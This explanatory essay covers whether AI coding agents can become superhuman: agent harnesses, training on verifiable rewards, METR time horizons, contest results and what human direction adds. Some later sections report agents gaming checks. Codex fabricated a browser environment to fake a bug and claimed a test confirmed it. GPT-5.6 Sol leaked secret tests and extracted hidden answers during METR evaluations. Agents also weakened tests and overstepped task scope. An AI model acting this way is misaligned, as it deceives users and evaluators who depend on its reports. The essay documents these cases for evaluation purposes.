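# Whether AI can become superhuman at coding, and what people add by directing it

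## Coding agents and the question in dispute

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and continues until it judges a software task finished. A language model by itself only produces text, including code. The software that turns it into an agent, called a harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions. Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in February 2025, combines a harness with the Claude models, and OpenAI's Codex does the same with the GPT models. A programmer types a request in ordinary English and gets back a change to a program.

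In 2026, coding agents wrote most of the new code at Anthropic and Google, but they still made mistakes that a good engineer would not make. Programmers and AI researchers disagree about what this means for the people who used to write the code.

### One bug report, step by step

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay on how much of the company's own work its models now do, uses the request "The export button isn't working, please fix it" as an example of the kind of task a new employee receives. Suppose the button exports a shop's orders to a spreadsheet.

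The harness sends the model this report, along with standing instructions and a list of tools for searching, opening and changing files and for running commands. The model replies with text, part of which is a request in a fixed format, for instance to search the project for the word "export". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the record of the session and sends the record back to the model, which replies with its next request. An agent works by repeating this exchange dozens or hundreds of times.

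After a few searches, the agent finds the function that builds the spreadsheet and sees that it probably fails on orders with no delivery date. It writes a short plan, then adds a small test containing an order without a date. The test fails, which supports the diagnosis. The agent then edits the function, changing perhaps three lines. The new test now passes, but when the agent runs the project's full set of tests, an older one fails because the monthly invoice uses the same function and expects a date in every row. The agent revises the fix and runs all the tests again. Once they pass, it submits the change with a summary, usually as a "pull request", a proposed change that somebody can inspect before it joins the shared code.

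SWE-bench, a standard test of coding models, has the same form. The model gets an open-source project and a real bug report, and its change must fix the issue and pass the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, models' scores rose from the low single digits to the top of the scale in two years. The loop also works for messier problems. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude tried one environment setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that such work normally takes two to three days.

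Fixing the export button is writing code, which is only one part of software engineering. The work also includes finding out what the shop's staff need from an export (requirements), dividing the program into parts so that a change to the export does not break the invoices (design), checking other engineers' changes before they go live (review), keeping the service running (operation) and altering it for years as the business changes (maintenance). Agents do some of each, and the crashed training jobs were a problem of operation. But a passing test shows only that the code did what the test checked. Anthropic has two criteria for good code, that it works and that another engineer can understand it and build on it, and it calls the evidence clear only for the first. Its staff do not fully agree about the second, though many think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and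 roughly as good by the middle of 2026.

### Training on results that a program can check

In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) attributes the improvement of coding agents to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 running on their models. Willison is an independent programmer who developed the data tool Datasette, so this is an informed outsider's explanation.

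In this kind of training, the model attempts the same task many times. A program checks each attempt, for example by running tests, and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the steps in successful attempts more probable and the steps in failed attempts less probable. One common version scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward of all attempts at that task from the attempt's own reward. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failing one scores 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Trainers therefore need a large supply of tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always.

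The method needs an enormous number of verdicts on the model's work, and they have to be quick, cheap and consistent. A set of tests can judge code in seconds, but no program can determine within the hour whether a design will be easy to change in three years, or whether customers wanted the feature. This kind of training therefore focuses mostly on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check automatically, and progress on them may not carry over to the rest of engineering. Faulty tests also do harm, because the model is rewarded for passing them even if it hasn't fixed the bug.

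An exercise that Anthropic repeats with every release shows how far a model can get when its goal is fixed and checkable. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the comparisons between models and with the researcher are more informative than the figure of 52 itself.

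### Measuring how much an agent can do

A count of solved tasks doesn't show how long those tasks would take a person. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, therefore measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For example, a model might solve 95% of four-minute tasks, 85% of fifteen-minute tasks, 70% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon would be four hours, and its 80% horizon would fall between fifteen minutes and an hour, at roughly 25 minutes.

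METR's time horizon measures task length by how long a person would take, and the agent may need far less time. A model with a half-day horizon could not replace an engineer for half a day, because it fails at half the tasks of that length. Anthropic, drawing on METR's measure, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 3 at about four minutes in March 2024 and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at twelve hours two years later. Many forecasts depend on whether this growth continues.

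The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale by jointly estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. The index can be used to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, but it measures general capability rather than software skill specifically.

### From November 2025 to November 2026

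Neither measure can show when programmers began to rely on agents. The evidence for that comes from practitioners and is limited because they describe their own work from memory, with no comparison group. Willison (2026) gives the fullest account in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*.

Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, places the first turning point in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Before then, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it did not clearly save him time. With Opus 4.5, the result was generally right at the first attempt, and Codex became similarly dependable. He notes that the models had improved only incrementally, but together with their harnesses they became reliable enough for daily use. A hypothetical example shows how a modest gain can have that effect. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand,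 checking an agent's attempt takes ten minutes, and repairing a bad attempt takes ninety. If 60% of attempts are bad, using the agent takes 64 minutes on average, which is longer than doing the job by hand. If 30% are bad, it takes 37 minutes. Many developers tried the new agents over the December holidays and began using them for real work in January.

In *November Inflection* (2026), Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, dates the change to the same month. He cites the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades, and has since shipped code written by agents under his direction. Fowler names GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's November release, while Willison names GPT-5.1. Fowler also quotes Willison on the shift, so their accounts are not independent, but Tornhill's experience is a separate case.

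Willison places the second turning point in June and July 2026, with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model in June, but it became unavailable three days later because of American export controls and returned on 1 July. He now uses "Fable class" for models that can solve a problem by brute force if the user defines a goal and supplies the tools they need. Fable 5 built its own screenshot mechanism and a logging server to find the cause of a display glitch in the Safari browser when asked to help with it. Later models of this class used five microphones in a cluttered room to locate the source of a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres.

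The third change, in September and October, concerned 3D modelling and games. In August Willison had Fable 5 build a game about a raccoon heist, which looked like a game but played badly. A version by another model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, was better but grew dull after a minute and a half. In a September talk, he used this to reassure the audience that people still had a role, since models seemed unable to design something fun. Then he told Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, to make a tedious strategy game of his a lot more fun. The model spent twelve hours playtesting and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining. This is one man's opinion of one game, but because no program can check whether a game is fun, it is some evidence against the idea that models improve only where a program can check the answer.

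By late November, Willison thought that the newest model, Fable 5.2, could build any software that a user could imagine and clearly describe. The user still has to do both, and Willison knows how they can go wrong. The previous winter, he got carried away with the new agents and implemented JavaScript in Python. He later described the result as buggy, slow and insecure, and admitted that nobody needed it.

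### What the share of AI-written code measures

Company figures show the same shift. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. In January 2026, a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90% (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's own essay gives more than 80% for May. The company's filing for a stock-market listing gives more than 90% for September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50% in late 2025. By April 2026, about 75% was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", according to chief executive Sundar Pichai, quoted in Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*.

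These numbers use different or undefined measures, so they do not form one series. Anthropic's figure for May counts lines merged into production, while its leaders' earlier public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code. The September figure comes from internal records, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the company did not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the code reaches users without human changes. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable because, as Thubron points out in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, some report new code and others report shipped code or work with AI assistance.

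Even a well-defined share would not measure autonomy, meaning how much an agent does without human direction. It records only who produced the text, so a line that an engineer dictated almost word for word counts the same as a line from an agent that worked overnight on a loose goal. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company thinks this figure overstates the gain in productivity. If engineers had kept typing as much code as before and Claude had supplied the rest, Claude's share would have been 87.5%, which fits the figure for May. Some engineers did stop typing altogether, as one employee told colleagues, but the share alone doesn't show this. For the three months to September, the filing gives more than forty-five times the 2024 volume per engineer. Such a large jump in one quarter suggests that the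 company may be counting something different, though more capable agents could explain part of it.

Figures on delegation are more relevant because they concern how much help the agent needed, which the share of code leaves out. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reports an August 2025 survey in which Anthropic's engineers said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones. By May 2026, on Anthropic's count, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two figures do not show a trend, because the survey covered all of an engineer's work, while the later figure covered only sessions people chose to give to Claude and relied on another copy of Claude as the judge.

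### Three expectations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would write all code for software engineers within a year, according to Shibu. Anthropic came close to that, leaving nearly all its code to a model, and kept hiring. Infobae reports that it grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, though that count includes many non-engineers.

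Some people expect that AI will soon need no engineers at all. They think today's gaps will close as earlier ones did, including models' inability to judge which problems are worth solving. Anthropic takes the possibility seriously and points out that models also once failed to explain why a joke is funny.

Others expect AI to be superhuman at some parts of coding and still need direction. That direction can be compensatory steering, in which a person makes up for something the model does badly, such as by noticing that a fix to the export has corrupted invoices that no test covers. It can also be goal-setting, such as deciding whether the shop should have an export at all. A better model needs less compensatory steering, but somebody would have to set goals even for a model with no weaknesses.

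Sceptics think the gaps are deep enough that AI will remain a tool. More computing power and data may not produce judgement. In that case, agents will keep getting faster at well-specified work while engineers remain responsible for everything around it. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, considers such a stall possible but unlikely.

The disagreement is partly about the word "superhuman", which can mean anything from beating an engineer at one timed exercise to making the whole profession unnecessary. The rest is empirical, and depends on which gaps in the agents' abilities remain, how quickly they close, and whether people who direct agents get better software than the agents produce alone.

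## What "superhuman at coding" means

People use "superhuman coding" for at least five achievements. The easiest is winning a programming contest, which is the only one with a referee. The others, in order of increasing difficulty, are producing more acceptable software for the same money or time, submitting changes that pass review without steering, and reaching each of two milestones that forecasters use, the automated coder and the superhuman coder. Steering means any human choice of task, context, design or correction that changes what an agent produces.

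### Winning contests

In a programming contest, everyone gets the same problems and the same amount of time, and an automatic judge runs each submitted program on hidden tests. The AtCoder World Tour Finals, held in Japan every year, have two divisions. In the heuristic division, contestants work on one open-ended problem, and better solutions earn more points. In the algorithm division, they solve mathematically difficult problems with programs that must be exact and efficient.

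Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, won the 2025 heuristic final, finishing about 9.5% ahead of an OpenAI model after ten hours, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The model worked without human help and beat the other eleven finalists.

OpenAI's system won the 2026 final easily, although the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to estimate.

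OpenAI also won the algorithm division, where its models had not been good enough to compete a year earlier. Its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that let it use more computing power on each problem, and it had no internet access. Its strengths still differed from those of the humans. It solved problem C in under an hour, while no human solved C or E. It needed about three hours for problem D, which the best human must also have solved, because a score of 4,300 requires A, B and either D or E under the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026).

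In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours. At the 2025 World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems, which no human team did. GPT-5 solved eleven, and an experimental model solved the remaining one on its ninth submission. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison (2025) that the models could run code but had no internet access. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its own system solved ten problems, which would have placed it second among the university teams. The next World Finals have not taken place yet, and the ICPC website lists them for 4–9 April 2027.

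The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school pupils. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that they ran an NVIDIA system on the 2026 problems before these became public. The system scored 535.4 points out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. The team applied the contest's limits on time, internet access and submissions, but the organisers did not supervise the run, so the result is unofficial.

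Their method also shows how a contest differs from ordinary work. In its general form, the system writes up to 200 candidate programs for a problem, submits ten of them, and uses the judge's feedback on which parts of the problem were solved to write the next batch, for five rounds. On the 2025 problems, the larger of the team's two general models averaged 304 points with one attempt per problem and 502 after five rounds. A gold medal required 438.3. Repeated attempts and the judge's feedback therefore accounted for almost two fifths of the model's final score. An engineer redesigning a shop's invoices has no judge to check each attempt against a known right answer. Contest problems also come with complete instructions, and nobody has to maintain the winning program afterwards.

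### More software for the same money

A contest score does not account for cost. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, says its agent used $1,300 of computing to beat 804 people in one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests. Whether that is cheap depends on what the solution is worth and what a person would have charged for it.

The second definition makes this comparison for ordinary software by dividing the total cost, including failed attempts and human checking, by the number of acceptable changes. Suppose an agent's attempt costs $20, a reviewer's time costs $25 per attempt, and seven of ten attempts are acceptable. Each acceptable change then costs $450 / 7, or about $64. If an engineer needs three hours at $100 an hour, gets the same review and succeeds nine times out of ten, each acceptable change costs $3,250 / 9, or about $361. The agent's cost is less than a fifth of the engineer's,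 even though it fails three times as often. But if the agent fails on every change that involves payments, a shop that relies on it alone won't get a working checkout.

In December 2025, the creator of Claude Code said that the tool had written all of his contributions to its code in the previous thirty days. Some programmers concluded that superhuman coders already existed. They argued that if an expert gets usable code faster by asking a machine than by writing it himself, the machine must be better at coding than he is. Another programmer replied by asking whether his editor is better at coding than he is if he uses its automatic refactoring tool to make a large change.

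Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a function. If the function's name appears in 400 places, a code editor can change it everywhere in a second, while a person might take an hour and miss one. The editor is superhuman at this job, but it is not a better programmer than its user, who decided that the function needed a new name and chose it.

So an expert's decision to delegate a job shows only that the tool is better value for that job. But a coding agent still does more than an editor. A refactoring tool applies a fixed rule, whereas an agent can start from "the export button isn't working" and work out which lines to change. As a tool takes on more kinds of work from vaguer requests, its user makes fewer decisions. The thought experiment doesn't establish how few decisions the user must be left with before the tool counts as a coder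 in its own right.

### Passing review without steering

The programmer who came up with the editor example would call an agent a superhuman coder once its changes could pass review on a competent team without a person choosing the architecture or stopping it from taking shortcuts. He still did both, though he typed only about 1% of his code by hand. Someone who disagreed with him had used "coder" only for a person who writes code and agreed that AI was not yet reliable at system design, so part of their dispute was about what the word means.

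He also described a case that would fail his test. A user of his program could lose the connection and return while the server was still working on a job, and the program then had to show the user the result once the job finished. Claude Opus 4.5 kept planning to send the update immediately on reconnection, so the user would have missed the result. He told it to queue the update behind the job. The agent added this to its plan but didn't implement it. When a test caught the omission, it departed from the plan again by sending an update after every job, and he had to tell it to reread the plan. He had to correct both the design and the execution, though newer models may not need either correction.

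This standard requires no more than what a competent engineer does every week, so an agent that meets it would be superhuman only if it were also faster or cheaper. The agent would still need someone to set the goal, in this case that users should be able to reconnect.

### The forecasters' two milestones

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about how AI could develop. The group's two milestones apply to all the coding at a leading AI company, not to individual code changes.

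The automated coder is the newer and easier milestone. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it as an AI that can do all of a company's coding, "replacing the project's entire coding staff". In the precise test, an AI company as it was at the end of 2025 loses all its human coders, and the AI can use 5% of the company's computing power. The AI passes if the company moves as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project defines the milestone as the point when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its programmers than give up coding with AI.

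Both versions compare AI alone with people alone, but a company deciding whether to keep its engineers has to compare AI alone with AI and people together. Suppose the engineers alone produce 100 units of work a month, the AI alone produces 120, and together they produce 250. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has reached the milestone. But if it dismissed the engineers, it would lose more than half its output.

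The newer wording has another weakness. A company that has used agents for years may own far more code than its engineers could maintain by hand. Because it depends on AI, it might then refuse to give it up, even if the same AI could not have replaced the staff of 2025.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, defined the superhuman coder for *AI 2027*. In their short version, it can do "any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does", but much faster and more cheaply. "AGI company" here means a company that is trying to build artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can. The full definition has these conditions:

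- **Cost:** the company can run all the agents on 5% of its computing budget.
- **Number:** there are 30 times as many agents as human research engineers.
- **Speed:** on average, each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Only the time to completion counts, so the agent need not think or type 30 times faster.
- **Range:** the agents can do the coding tasks in any of the researchers' areas of expertise.
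- **What is left to people:** the tasks include implementing experiments "but not ideation/prioritization", that is, coming up with experiments and deciding which matter most.

A company with 200 research engineers would have 6,000 agents, each 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Together they would do as much coding as 180,000 copies of that engineer, or 900 for every engineer on the staff. An automated coder only has to match the existing staff using the same 5% of computing power, which the AI Futures Project calls "a weaker efficiency requirement".

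Lifland and Jurkovic also list abilities that an AI would need to reach this milestone. One is making large changes to projects of more than 500,000 lines. Another is doing such work without ready-made tests, from "only a vague high-level description of what the project should deliver", which people would still have to provide.

### Three ways to compare an AI with people

The five definitions use three comparisons. Under **dominance**, the AI is at least as good as people at every task. Under **aggregate superiority**, it produces better total output than people, and strength at one task can make up for weakness at another. Under **replacement**, a company that already uses the AI could remove its people without losing anything.

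Suppose a product requires ten tasks, and a person needs an hour for each. An AI does nine of them in six minutes each and always fails the tenth. The table also includes a variant in which the AI can do the tenth task but needs five hours.

| Who does the work | Time | Tasks per hour | Finished products per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 10 hours for ten tasks | 1 | 0.10 |
| The AI alone, failing the tenth task | 0.9 hours for nine tasks | 10 | 0 |
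| The AI, with a person doing the tenth task | 1.9 hours for ten tasks | 5.3 | 0.53 |
| The AI alone, taking five hours for the tenth task | 5.9 hours for ten tasks | 1.7 | 0.17 |

The AI that fails the tenth task does not have dominance, because a person is better at that task. It does not achieve replacement either, because without the person the number of finished products falls from about one every two hours to none. Whether it has aggregate superiority depends on what counts as output. The AI completes ten times as many tasks per hour as a person, so it is far ahead if every completed task has value on its own, as separate bug fixes might. But it produces nothing if only finished products count.

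A team of people and AI can be superhuman even when the AI by itself is not. Together, a person and the AI complete 5.3 tasks an hour, more than five times as many as a person alone. There would be no product without the person, but counting tasks can also make people look like a burden, because the AI completes ten an hour alone.

In the variant, the AI finishes the tenth task but takes five times as long as a person would. It now has aggregate superiority on both measures, because it completes a product in 5.9 hours and a person needs ten. It still lacks dominance. Replacement also fails, because the product would take 1.9 hours if a person did the tenth task.

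An AI can therefore have aggregate superiority despite a persistent capability gap, meaning a part of the work that it does worse than a competent engineer, as long as its strengths outweigh the gap. Such a gap always rules out dominance. It also rules out replacement if a person who fills the gap improves the result, but this does not guarantee anyone a job. If the AI's five hours cost $10, the person's hour costs $100 and nobody is waiting for the product, the company may accept the slower result to save money.

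The contests fit the first two comparisons. OpenAI's systems showed dominance in points over a handful of problems at the ICPC in 2025 and in AtCoder's algorithm division in 2026, where they solved every problem that any human solved. The IOI result shows only aggregate superiority, because a system can have a higher total without matching the best contestant on every problem. Cost per acceptable change is also an aggregate measure. Unsteered review is closest to replacement, but it covers only the person who corrects the agent, not the one who decides what to ask for.

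The two milestones are harder to classify because their wording varies. The description of the automated coder sounds like replacement, but its test measures aggregate superiority. The short definition of the superhuman coder requires dominance. The full definition requires the AI to be capable of every coding task but sets a speed requirement only "on average", so the AI could be slower than a person at a few of them. Elsewhere, Lifland and Jurkovic write that it must "overall do as good of a job as the combination of all human programmers", which is an aggregate standard. An AI with one weakness might meet this last standard but fail both the short and full definitions.

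### Why choosing research directions is a separate skill

An AI could be better than people at every coding task and still be worse than them at deciding which experiments to run. The AI Futures Project calls this second skill research taste, which covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. The project has a separate, later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, that includes research taste. To reach it, an AI must be able to automate all the coding and have research taste equal to that of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best human researcher.

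Coding and judging research ideas can improve at different speeds, partly because training works best where a program can check the result. Researchers may learn whether an idea is good only after an expensive experiment, and they rarely find out what the experiments they rejected would have shown.

Faster coding also can't make up for poor choices. Suppose a laboratory has twenty ideas, two of them good, and enough computing power to test four. A superhuman coder could prepare all twenty experiments in an afternoon, but the laboratory would still have to choose four. If it chose at random, it would test 4 × 2/20 = 0.4 good ideas on average. A researcher with excellent taste might pick both good ones. Better code would help a little if the experiments then needed less computing power, since the laboratory could test five or six ideas.

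The forecasters expect coding ability and research taste to improve together. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the first superhuman coder would have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company, but they did not include this in the definition.

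## What coding models still do badly, and what they have learned to do

Programmers who use agents every day now complain more about code that works but is wrong for the project than about code that fails. In *You have to beat the models at something*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke says it has been a long time since he saw an agent make a simple logic error, such as a loop that stops one item early. The mistakes he still finds are the kind a good engineer would make knowing nothing about the system.

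### The mistakes of a capable newcomer

Goedecke sorts these mistakes into ignorance and paranoia. Errors of ignorance happen when the agent doesn't know enough about the codebase (all of a project's code). It rewrites something that already exists, changes the wrong system or departs from the company's usual style. Suppose the online shop has a module that writes dates in each customer's local format. An agent that hasn't come across this module adds its own date code to the export. All the tests pass, but when the shop later changes its date format, the export no longer matches the invoices.

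Errors of paranoia produce defensive code against problems that cannot happen or do not matter. Goedecke's examples include checking a value three times when the program sets it only once, and building a complicated system because some data might be ten milliseconds out of date.

One task in METR's *Research Update* (2025) was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote a version that begins by checking the type of each of its three inputs, while the human version has no type checks. The model's version then calculates the number of visible characters by adding one to a count, and checks whether the result is zero, which is impossible. The extra lines do little harm when the program runs, but everyone who reads the code later has to work out whether the cases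 they check for can occur.

Poor design choices are harder to see because the program may still work perfectly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked a model to create one function to handle every warning in a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if an engineer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will get there. Missing knowledge doesn't explain this mistake, since the request stated the requirement.

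### Mistakes about what the user wanted

An agent can also do good work that isn't what the user needs. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the programmer Edward Yang imagines asking an agent for a calculator that runs in a terminal. If the agent also built a test suite, a crash reporter and a system for collecting usage data, most users would be baffled. But if the user planned to release the program to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. The request is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from the request alone what to build.

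Yang distinguishes an assistant, whose first duty is to follow instructions, from a senior engineer, who works out what the project needs, including things nobody asked for. An experienced engineer who joins a company to lead a large project spends the first weeks reading code, talking to people and doing small jobs. But users would be surprised if a coding agent started asking about other teams' priorities. Part of the gap therefore comes from what people expect agents to do, which a more capable model would not change by itself.

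A related fault is making changes beyond the assigned task. An agent asked to repair the export button might also reorganise the invoice code, which gives the reviewer more to read and may introduce bugs. Lu and colleagues' benchmark checks for this by limiting which files and how many lines a solution may change.

The agent may also game the test, satisfying the check without doing the job. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes a case from 2025 in which he asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a user interface bug. After several answers that could not be right, Codex named a plausible change and claimed that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video as proof. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but when he tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he discovered that Codex had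 built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. Gaming is worse than the other faults in that it spoils the evidence users rely on to catch them.

Unclear writing is another weakness. Agents write plans, summaries of their changes and answers to reviewers' questions, and a reviewer who can't follow the explanation will struggle to check the code. Goedecke thinks newer models write worse than older ones, even though they code better. He calls the style of recent Anthropic models "Claudish" and makes up an example that begins "Charge the current-leg's saved-prefix occupancy on a clean, eager path". He says this is because companies can't grade good writing automatically and have put problem-solving first. He also suspects that the odd phrasing comes from the compressed notes models produce while reasoning, only partly translated into ordinary English, but his only evidence is that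 the two look similar.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, had several of these faults. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects reactions to new models in his newsletter thezvi, described it as very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom. It solved extremely hard problems but often misunderstood what the user wanted. He also reported that it often went beyond the task it was given, which he linked to its skill at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its new models "nice to work with".

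Every, a company of 30 people that tries out new models on its own work, reported that nobody on its team who tested Astra switched back to it. When the team asked Astra to code a complete product, it stopped too soon. Other users were happy with it, particularly those with hard mathematical or scientific problems. One engineer called it an excellent code reviewer but had no plans to let it build or design anything. Another rated it equal to the leading Claude models in intelligence, worse in judgement and much better at writing clearly. Every, however, considered its writing a step back.

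These are impressions that people chose to share, so they can't show how often Astra misreads a request. One measurement conflicts with them. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave Astra an alignment score of 37.6%, against 9.3% for the next best model, largely because Astra asked for permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz doubts that such scores measure the right thing. He had thought the weakness he describes in Astra was gone, which suggests that training a new model can bring back a fault that earlier models had lost.

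### Passing tests and passing review

Firmer evidence on code quality comes from METR, which has twice compared automatic test results with human reviewers' verdicts. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent's changes passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR inspected 15 of the changes and judged that none was ready to use. Each had at least three of five kinds of problem, such as too few tests, poor documentation or wrong formatting. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to make even the changes that passed all the tests ready to use, about a third of the time the developers had needed for the whole task.

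The second and larger study is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 changes by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had previously accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers still rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. They rejected some for style, and others because they broke something else or did not fix the reported problem.

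METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after a reviewer objects. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and a commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better* objected that it leaves out the jump in quality that many users noticed with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Test scores in the study rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers. This is weak evidence of a growing gap, since the difference is no longer statistically significant when only the leading model of each period is included.

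The FrontierCode benchmark that Lu and colleagues introduced in June 2026 includes results for a later model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who specified what they would require before accepting a change. A solution that misses any essential requirement scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. If the averages come from comparable runs, it scored about 87% on the easiest 50.

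The 13.4% score is less bad than it looks, because Cognition selected the tasks for their difficulty and gives no score for human engineers. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes they reviewed, so a good engineer would probably also score well below 100%. Several stronger models have also come out since June. Still, Opus 4.8 scored low on tasks that required smaller changes than some other benchmarks do, which suggests that quality was an obstacle separate from the amount of code.

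### A score that depends on how cheating counts

METR's time horizon also relies on automatic checks, and in June 2026 these did not produce a usable result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

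The result depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate in the middle row is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

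METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The first may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The last counts a stolen answer the same as one the model worked out. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR published the post under an agreement that let OpenAI review it, but says the review changed none of its conclusions.

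METR adds that the wording of a task and the instructions in the harness can affect how often a model cheats. Benchmark designers have begun to penalize cheating. Version 1.1 of FrontierCode gives zero to any run that looks up a solution on the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Ordinary projects usually have no such check, so someone has to notice when an agent makes a failing test pass by weakening the test.

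### Half the time and four times out of five

A model that can complete long tasks half the time may reach 80% success only on much shorter ones. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes half the time, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the task length for 80% success was only 27 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's estimate was at least 16 hours at 50% success, and Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos hits 3 hour METR horizon* gives 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

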